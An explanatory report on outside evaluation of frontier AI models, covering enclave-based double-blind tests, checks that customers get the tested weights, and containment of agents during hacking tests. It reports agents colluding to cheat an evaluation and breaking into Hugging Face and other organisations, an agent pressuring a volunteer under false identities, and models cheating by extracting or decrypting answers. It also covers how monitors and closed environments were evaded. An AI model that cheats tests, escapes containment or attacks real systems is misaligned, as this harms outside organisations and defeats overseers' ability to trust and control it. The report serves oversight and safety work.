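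Mutual approval also gives the developer a veto. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) note that companies could refuse any question in every use of OpenMined's system so far. They argue that developers can no longer cite secrecy as a conclusive reason for turning researchers away, and that a law could require them to accept important studies. The claim about secrecy looks premature for frontier models, given what the trials have achieved so far.

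### A trial run with public data

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute tried the procedure in 2024. The three organizations used GPT-2, an old open model from OpenAI, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential ones, so no real secrets were at risk. The enclave ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

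With everyone on a call together, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on and run a test with only five questions, on a model that anyone could download. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the other 96 percent of the time preparing, reading and approving code.

The secrecy was also incomplete. The evaluators could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. Participants complained about how much technical detail they had to take in. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without showing the certificates behind it.

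### Gemini and the reserved prompts

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came two years later. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. Google had released this small model the year before, so the trial was not a pre-launch test.

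AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tested the model first, using prompts that no model had ever processed from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. The prompts were meant to elicit harmful answers about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unpublished prompts, which focused on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, and the evaluators did not see the weights.

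The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. Rajore and colleagues' timings suggest the figure is about right for a moderately sized language model on one GPU.

Google DeepMind's announcement, OpenMined's account and the technical paper by Trask and colleagues give no test scores. They also omit how many prompts the evaluators used and how often the model gave a harmful answer. A failure rate for each type of harm would reveal almost nothing about the prompts, so secrecy can't be the reason for the omission. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can complete such a test with real secrets, but these accounts don't show how safe the model is.

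### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues list several ways in which the pilot fell short of their design. The most important is that some of Google's code stayed hidden without any check against an allow-list. To let AVERI check everything, Google would have had to run Gemini using only components from open-source libraries, and the team decided that this was too much engineering for the project. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted it, but could not verify for itself that the code was unable to send out AVERI's prompts.

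Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys that they don't have. However, the source code is public, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

An enclave normally offers good protection because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break it. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI was hiding its prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which AVERI relied on to confirm that Google's machine was running the right software. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because neither Anthropic nor the British institute owned the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the enclave.

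The pilot is still better than a promise not to keep logs. Whatever the software stores in the enclave becomes unreadable when the machine shuts down, so an accidental leak is much less likely. The gaps matter more to an evaluator worried about deliberate copying, who should ask for the enclave to run in another company's cloud and should personally verify the report.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. An outside review of a related Google system gives some idea of the work involved. The security company NCC Group (2025) examined Private AI Compute, which Google uses to process people's data with AI in a protected environment. The review took ten consultants a total of 100 person-days, even though it excluded the AMD-based platform underneath. A team of five would need 20 working days for the same work, as long as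 the whole testing window in the European code. Most of this work has to happen before the new model is ready, perhaps on its predecessor, so that the reviewers only have to read what has changed.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of enclaves. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mention three kinds of attack on earlier designs. Some picked up data that leaked between programs inside a processor, some disturbed the chip so that it made revealing mistakes, and some inferred secrets from side effects such as how long a calculation took. Trask and colleagues argue that these discoveries helped the technology mature. That is plausible, but they wrote when protected GPUs were still in public testing and had had less time to mature in this way.

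An evaluator can refuse machines without the latest security fixes, but this doesn't protect against a weakness that only an attacker knows about. An attacker who can open the machine also has more options than one working over a network. For models so dangerous that governments may try to steal them, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the research organisation RAND, which recommends enclaves that also resist physical attack.

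How much this matters depends on how hazardous the stolen questions are. Isaac and colleagues suggest that double-blind tests would suit government bodies with highly sensitive evaluations. Those governments would then have to trust the chip makers as well, which may be harder for governments outside the United States, where AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are based.

### Models too large for one machine

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s before counting working space. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, and the connections between them have to be as secure as the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these connections out of their analysis.

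Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that even when the traffic is encrypted, its timing could reveal something about a model's design. They plan to test across many machines next. Until someone manages this, double-blind evaluation works for small models but not for the largest ones, whose dangerous abilities worry evaluators most.

Enclaves are also harder to use for tests in which the model interacts with other computers. Both trials put fixed questions to a model. A hacking test needs target computers, and an agent that searches the web needs an internet connection, which the enclave is supposed to block. For a hacking test, the evaluator would have to put the target computers inside the enclave, and both sides would have more code to approve.

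### The same weights at launch

Even a perfect enclave cannot guarantee that customers get the model the evaluator tested. *Ensuring mutual privacy* compares this problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which some cars contained software that recognised official tests from clues such as steering wheel position and adjusted the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer would not need such software, because it knows which copy of the model it uploaded for testing. It could upload an unusually cautious version and sell a less cautious one.

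A hash of the weights would make this harder. The attestation report covers only the software running when the enclave started, and the weights arrive later, in the fifth step. So the two sides have to approve code that hashes the weights on arrival and attaches the hash to the test result. As with a hashed test plan, the hash exposes any change without revealing the contents. It is stronger than the arbitrary version number that *Ensuring mutual privacy* suggests as a first step, because a developer could give two different models the same number. Trask and colleagues don't mention such a hash in their account of the Gemini pilot.

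Somebody then has to compare the fingerprint with the model that customers use. Publishing the same hash on launch day wouldn't prove a match, because the developer could copy the hash while serving a different model. The machines that serve customers would have to compute the hash themselves and produce their own attestation reports, or an auditor would have to inspect them. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping an audited model for another as a feature that future systems could include.

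Companies already run AI services for the public in protected environments. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it had built such a platform with Apple for Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling users' requests confidentially. If a developer's machines attached a signed fingerprint of the model's weights to every reply, outsiders could check replies at random. By the 3/n rule, 300 random checks without a mismatch would support a claim that weights other than the tested ones answer fewer than 1 percent of requests.

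| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The approved software ran on a genuine chip | An attestation report that the evaluator has checked |
| Particular weights produced the answers | A hash of the weights, computed inside the enclave and attached to the result |
| Customers get those weights | A matching hash from the machines that serve customers |
| Customers get the same system | Matching hashes for the system prompt, filters and settings too |
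| The questions were good and the marking was fair | Review by someone who is allowed to read them |

A mismatch doesn't prove that the developer cheated. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash completely even if the model behaves almost the same. A late round of training to fix a fault that the evaluator found also changes the hash. In either case, the developer should explain the change and have the evaluator repeat part of the test on the new version, as after any other late change.

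Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help contain a dangerous model. If the model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would shut down immediately. But the procedure they describe measures each layer only as it loads, so it would not detect changes to a running program. Containment would require continued measurement, which the pilot did not test.

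### Should the developer see the questions?

The case for double-blind testing assumes that both sides have good reasons for secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy* defines the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same two sets with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when neither overlap is empty:

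P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first overlap includes things like weights and training data. The second includes the evaluator's questions, even though the developer doesn't need to read them. The developer needs to know that an evaluator using a model with its safeguards off is staying within the agreed limits, and it usually checks by watching the evaluator, which reveals the questions. An enclave can remove this second overlap because the approved code determines what the evaluator can do, so nobody has to watch.

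The paper also considers the objection that secrecy prevents scrutiny, so nobody notices a bad test. It suggests that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that tests should be only as secret as their content requires. This is reasonable, though accrediting an evaluator doesn't guarantee that each of its question sets is good.

The other objection is that secrecy makes the evaluator's work worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods. The paper replies that developers can give evaluators more information about the model without seeing the test. But the American and British testers who broke Anthropic's filters could talk to the company's staff every day, and no document would have answered all their questions.

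Secrecy is most useful for tests that produce a score, because the evaluator wants to use the same questions on the next model and the developer gains little from reading them. It makes it harder to find and fix weaknesses. Google couldn't see Gemini's answers in the pilot, so it couldn't dispute AVERI's judgement of an answer or fix the fault that caused it. An evaluator could compromise by giving the developer a few prompts the model failed and never using them again.

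### Taking the model to the patients

Medical researchers faced a similar problem earlier, because hospitals can't simply give patients' scans to every company that wants to test a model. MedPerf, an MLCommons platform, originally sent the model to each hospital so that the private data could stay there. This protects the patients, but the company has to trust every hospital with a copy of its model.

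In August 2026, Mitchell reported in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf could now run in Google's protected cloud environment, which exposes neither the patient data nor the model's code. Trask and colleagues cite a use of MedPerf with encrypted medical imaging models. These models are usually far smaller than a frontier language model, so they are less likely to need many machines.

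The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant could use the same approach to test its supplier's model on real letters, without the supplier seeing the letters or the hospital getting the weights. The hospital's pharmacists would mark the answers. If the enclave is in a cloud data centre, the letters still have to leave the hospital, although encrypted, and the data protection officer should confirm that the law and the hospital's own rules allow this. A hospital can't review thousands of lines of code, so it would rely on a platform that someone else has checked. It should ask who checked it and whether the supplier also owns the cloud.

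### Looking inside the model without copying it

So far, evaluators have used enclaves for black-box tests. Developers are even less willing to give outsiders white-box access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its weights. Evaluators could, for example, change the model's internal signals to see whether it becomes more cautious, or look for patterns that point to a backdoor. The paper treats enclaves as one of several safeguards, along with contracts and supervised visits.

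*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a way to provide this access inside an enclave. Evaluators would get the signals they need for their analysis through a standard interface, without receiving the raw weights. Everything leaving the enclave would pass through a controlled exit that limits how much of the model anyone could extract. The paper offers three versions of the design that divide trust among the participants differently, so a developer that rejects one might accept another.

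Suppose the exit lets out one megabyte per test. For the trillion-parameter model above, that is a millionth of the weights, so an evaluator could not steal a useful share of them in any reasonable number of tests. But some trade secrets are as small as a single number, such as the width of a network's layers, which output probabilities can reveal. A limit on volume can't protect a secret like that, so someone also has to check what kind of information goes out. The stricter that check is, the less the evaluator can learn.

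The paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but nobody has yet built the interface for evaluators or shown that it works. The paper calls for a small pilot facility. A good first test would use an open model with a deliberately hidden backdoor. If evaluators using the interface find the backdoor about as often as evaluators who have the weights, developers will find it harder to argue that they can't safely offer access through the interface.

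## Keeping the test environment closed

An enclave keeps people from reading what is inside it, but testers of some models also have to protect other people from the model. An agent, which acts through tools, can harm outsiders before launch if its test environment (every machine, account and network connection it can reach) is more open than the testers think. This happened in 2026 to OpenAI, to a contractor that worked for four developers, and to Britain's AI Security Institute.

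### Secrets and actions

Confidentiality concerns who can read the weights, questions and test records, while containment concerns what the system's actions can affect. A test can have either without the other. A computer with no network connection contains an agent fairly well, even if everyone in the office can read the questions on it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, but its models still broke into other organisations' systems.

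The hospital with the discharge-letter assistant could make the same mistake. The hospital's invented patient records would harm nobody if they leaked, but if the assistant were connected to the live appointments system, it could cancel a real patient's scan during the test. If staff made up phone numbers for the fictitious patients, some might belong to real people, who could then get messages about someone else's heart medicine.

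### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an in-house test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and 700 took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

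The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its hacking tests, but the people in charge of the repair did not know what the first team had seen in May. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI connected them to the break-in only on 20 July,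 four days after Hugging Face made it public.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The account of the missed warnings also comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review did not cover May or June.

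### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs for signs of internet access. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests in an environment built by Irregular, a security company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but Irregular and Anthropic had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the connection was open. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers.

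Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found while collecting records for METR and disclosed in September. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

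Other developers had used the same contractor. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test run by Irregular. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at a company it didn't name, but it has not released a full report, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google had seen no need to announce it because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

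Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the cases to a single test scenario and argues that they are not materially separate incidents. One of the scenario's invented companies had a name that matched a real web address. But Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause doesn't make the cases a single incident. He is right, at least from the point of view of the affected organisations, each of which had its own damage to repair.

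### Whether the model will stop by itself

Google's defence was that Gemini stopped in all three cases without doing further damage. Anthropic made a similar point in July about an unreleased research model, which had ended its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic later reran that model from various points in the record, it carried on attacking most of the time. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck, and Gemini's three stops are weak evidence for the same reason. Gemini had also entered the companies' systems before it stopped.

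Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that they were not in one. In reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

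Newer models do better, but testers still can't rely on them to stop. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems.

### A government test with the internet on

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

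In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The challenge was partly to blame because, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made success seem impossible without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved when the instructions were complete. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it concedes that it didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

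### In-house, contracted and government tests

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with how evaluations are supplied rather than as four separate failures by models. This view explains why so many cases involved one contractor, Irregular, but avoiding Irregular would not have been enough to keep a developer safe.

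| Who ran the test | Internet access | Who noticed first | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in-house | Blocked, but the agents got past the controls | Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, and monitoring of all tests in which its most capable models use tools |
| Irregular, for four developers | Open by mistake | Anthropic, when it reviewed old runs | Irregular cut off internet access, and Anthropic set conditions for outside testers |
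| AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | The institute's security staff, within about three days | Staff must justify internet access, and will monitor tests as they run |

"In-house" and "external" describe who runs a test, not whether the environment is closed. A developer that hires an outside evaluator for independence still has to check the evaluator's network. It also has to check the network if embedded evaluators, whom several developers promised to admit that September, run agents on the company's machines.

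### What the incidents cost testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. The pause was brief for its own staff but longer for outside testers of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the outside testers' work had resumed under new conditions, so their halt may have lasted up to 27 working days, longer than the whole testing window suggested in the European code. The halt evidently didn't cover every test of an Anthropic model, because two days after it began, the British institute started the runs that went wrong, using Mythos 5, which had already launched.

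OpenAI's pauses also slowed its work. Its first response, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, was to impose strict controls at the expense of research speed.

The lasting drawback of a closed environment is that it makes hacking tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model that can't may look less dangerous than it is. According to Semafor, the company has nevertheless cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Testers can recover some realism by putting the tools an agent needs into the closed environment beforehand, but this takes time, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of runs. A developer that wants a contractor to test realistically and safely has to allow more time than that.

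### Before the first run

Most of the checks below come from the conditions Anthropic now sets for outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The rest are based on what went wrong in the summer.

1. Close the network. The only connection out of the environment should be to the model's API. Anthropic wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. Someone who didn't build the environment should do it, because in the Irregular tests neither company knew that the connection was open.
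2. Remove live credentials. No password or key that works on a real system should be inside the environment, and the key to the model's API should stay outside it.
3. Write down the scope. The prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over descriptions such as "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. Staff should also check invented company names against real web addresses before each run, since people register new ones all the time.
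4. Make sure the task has a solution within that scope. Agents that can't succeed in the intended way are more likely to look for another.
5. Monitor the run live. The monitor needs to know the scope, because almost everything an agent does in a hacking test looks suspicious. It should also watch network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanations made the environment seem simulated.
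6. Name the person who can stop the run, and make sure someone with that power is always on call. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule, doubt is a reason to stop.
7. Agree who will notify outsiders, and how quickly. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations three days after identifying its first three incidents. Google told TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* source, Reuters, that it had made sure the three companies knew, but it gave no date. The contract should set a deadline and require the contractor to warn its other clients, who may have the same problem.

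The hospital can do most of this in an afternoon. It needs a separate copy of the appointments system, phone numbers that reach nobody, and a staff member who watches the test and can disconnect the assistant.

These checks would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents, where the connection was open. They are less reliable against a model that can break out of a properly closed environment, as OpenAI's did. For such models, Anthropic asks testers to let the model try to get out before the real test begins. This trial should run without internet access and under close supervision, ideally with a second closed environment around the first, and the model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. If it fails, that is only moderately reassuring. The real test may include thousands of runs, and in any of them the model could find a weakness it missed in the trial. A model that can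 hide its abilities in other tests could also hide them in this one.

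## Reading a test report: what an outsider can verify

Customers, regulators and journalists rarely see a test environment or its logs. They see a report, usually from the developer, whose main message is that the company tested the model and it passed. That message combines six claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. The testers ran the test as described, including the number of attempts, the tools and the marking rules.
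2. They ran it on the stated model, with the stated safeguards.
3. The model had not seen the questions or the answers.
4. The report covers every relevant run, including the ones that went badly.
5. Customers get the system that the testers examined.
6. The test is close enough to real use to predict what will happen there.

A test report should state its marking rules because they can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half the time. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and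 counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and a reader who saw only one of them without its marking rule would learn very little.

A model can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while taking a benchmark of difficult web searches, recognised which benchmark it was and decrypted the answers. Searching the training data for leaked questions would not have revealed this.

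### Help for novices, tested five ways

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives novices no material help with a hazardous task. It recruited 60 novices for an uplift study and gave half of them the model and the other half only internet search. Three people in each group succeeded. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 30) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

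The model might raise novices' success rate from 10 percent to 25 percent, and this study could easily miss it. A reader should first ask how much help the developer would count as "material".

If the developer runs the study in-house on non-confidential data, the novices do a harmless stand-in task. The developer can publish the instructions and marking scheme so that anyone can repeat the study on the launched product, which is harder under the other arrangements. But the stand-in task leaves out the most dangerous steps, and only the developer knows whether it ran earlier studies with worse results.

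In a remote outside test, the evaluator brings its own questions and marks the answers itself, so it has first-hand knowledge of both. It has to take the developer's word for which model is answering. It may also have too little time to test whether novices can use the answers. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days, reduced the scope of its work, and then got only four days, according to a disclosure quoted by NPR. An evaluator can mark a model's answers in four days, but it would struggle to recruit novices and watch them try to use those answers.

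The developer may also control what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

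An embedded evaluator can look for the two missing studies by searching the company's records and asking the staff who would have run them. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the review. Charnock and colleagues list four possibilities: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Readers who are told only that the review took place know that somebody had the chance to check the claim about novices, but not whether they did.

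A classified test gives the best evidence about the hazard because cleared specialists can use the real task instead of a stand-in, but the public may learn nothing from the results.

A double-blind test would keep hazardous questions from the developer, but someone would still have to judge what a novice could do with the model's answers.

The table names whoever can check each claim directly. Where no outsider can, it gives the party whose word they depend on.

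| Claim | In-house, non-confidential data | Remote outside test | Embedded assessment | Classified test | Double-blind test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test run as described | Developer | Evaluator | Evaluator | Agency | Both sides, by approving the code |
| Stated model | Developer | Developer's word | Evaluator, from internal records | Developer's word | Evaluator, if the enclave hashes the weights |
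| Unseen questions | Developer, by searching its training data | Evaluator, until it sends them | Evaluator, with access to training data | Agency | Evaluator |
| All runs reported | Developer | Evaluator, for its own runs | Evaluator, for the records it can see | Agency, for its own runs | Evaluator, for its own runs |
| Launched system is the tested one | Developer | Developer's word | Evaluator, if it stays until launch | Developer's word | Anyone, if customers' machines publish signed hashes |
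| Represents real use | Nobody fully | Nobody fully | Evaluator in part, from staff use | Agency in part, for the hazardous steps | Nobody fully |
| Whose word the public depends on | The developer's | The evaluator's for the test, the developer's for the model | The evaluator's, within its right to publish | The agency's, if it publishes anything | The evaluator's for the questions, the chip maker's for the software |

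A developer can combine these arrangements. For example, an embedded evaluator could confirm that the agency's copy of the model has the same weights as the one about to launch, which would fill one of the main gaps in the classified test.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how far readers can rely on an outside audit. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's findings rather than the safety of the model, so an auditor could conclude in an AAL-4 audit that a company is dangerous.

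| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
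| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

An audit moves up a level when the auditor can check more things directly and has to assume less. A remote test of whether the model helps novices would fit AAL-1. For AAL-2, the auditor might also read the company's own studies, interview the people who ran them, and find out which employees can use a version without safeguards. Otherwise the auditor could approve the filters on the public product while hundreds of staff use the model without them. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor judges the whole organisation by one part of it.

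To go beyond AAL-2, the auditor would have to stop assuming that the company's records are complete and genuine. The auditor might compare the records with usage logs from the computing hardware to look for studies that the company didn't mention. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that the company could not have hidden a study that mattered.

The auditors also need checking. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so it would supervise their own employers.

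### What supports the Opus 5.5 findings

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators that tested the model before its launch on 22 September 2026, but a reader still has to find out which findings have outside support.

| Finding | Outside support | What rests on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | METR's capability tests | Measurements of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
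| It does not reach CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons | None cited in the card's summary | The tests, the comparison with an earlier model, and the verdict |
| It shows no sign of developing new kinds of cyberattack | None cited in the card's summary | The internal test suite and the verdict |
| It tries to get round its limits about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 | METR did not assess alignment | The scenarios, the marking and the comparison |

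METR's review was narrower than a reader of the announcement might assume. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days, half the European code's example period. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Such tasks help answer the first question, but they can't show how fast Anthropic's researchers had been working.

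METR worked unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR did not check whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic fairly describes the outside results as "consistent with" its own decision, but METR did not make or confirm that decision.

One of Anthropic's reasons is that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. That estimate concerns a later internal model, so it doesn't refute the September finding. But because the figure is so close to two, the conclusion depends heavily on how someone measures the pace of research, and outsiders can't repeat that measurement.

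On biology, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In an exercise with the later Mythos 5.2, released in November, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants Anthropic to state what result would put a model above it. Until Anthropic does, an outsider who repeated every test still couldn't tell whether the model should pass.

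Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, and doesn't claim that the model gives novices no help. In its card for Opus 5, the company explained that it applies this label conservatively because it is hard to be sure whether a model passes the threshold. The case for launching Opus 5.5 therefore depends on its safeguards, so the most relevant evidence is how well they resist attack.

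The card's agent tests also covered a different system from the one customers use, because Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without its extra production safeguards. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any Anthropic compared. Customers may get safer behaviour, partly because Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The low refusal rate is easier to believe than the 85 percent improvement, because Anthropic had little reason to invent an unflattering result.

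Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in August, the month before it launched Opus 5.5. In July, it had called the risk from Opus 5 "very low". The August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so anyone comparing the two models' cards should check that the terms still mean the same.

Outsiders can review such a risk report properly if the company lets them read all of it. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its review covered only the version dated 11 February. It reviewed a revised version from 3 March separately and promised an update if later changes to the public text affected its opinion. SecureBio's review of the weapons chapter in the August report may similarly support Anthropic's judgements on biology.

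### After the tests end

None of the testing arrangements compared can establish how a system will behave once many people use it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Each step adds ways the test can differ from real use.

The developer may also update the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they suggest matching the checks to how fast things change. Auditors would periodically do deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. They would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would continuously monitor the live product for changes in its settings or behaviour.

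An outsider can do a simple version of this monitoring by putting the same 50 questions to a product every week. If the answers change more than they usually do from week to week, the old test results may no longer apply. The outsider won't know whether the developer changed the model, the system prompt or a filter, but can ask the developer.

### Models that recognise a test

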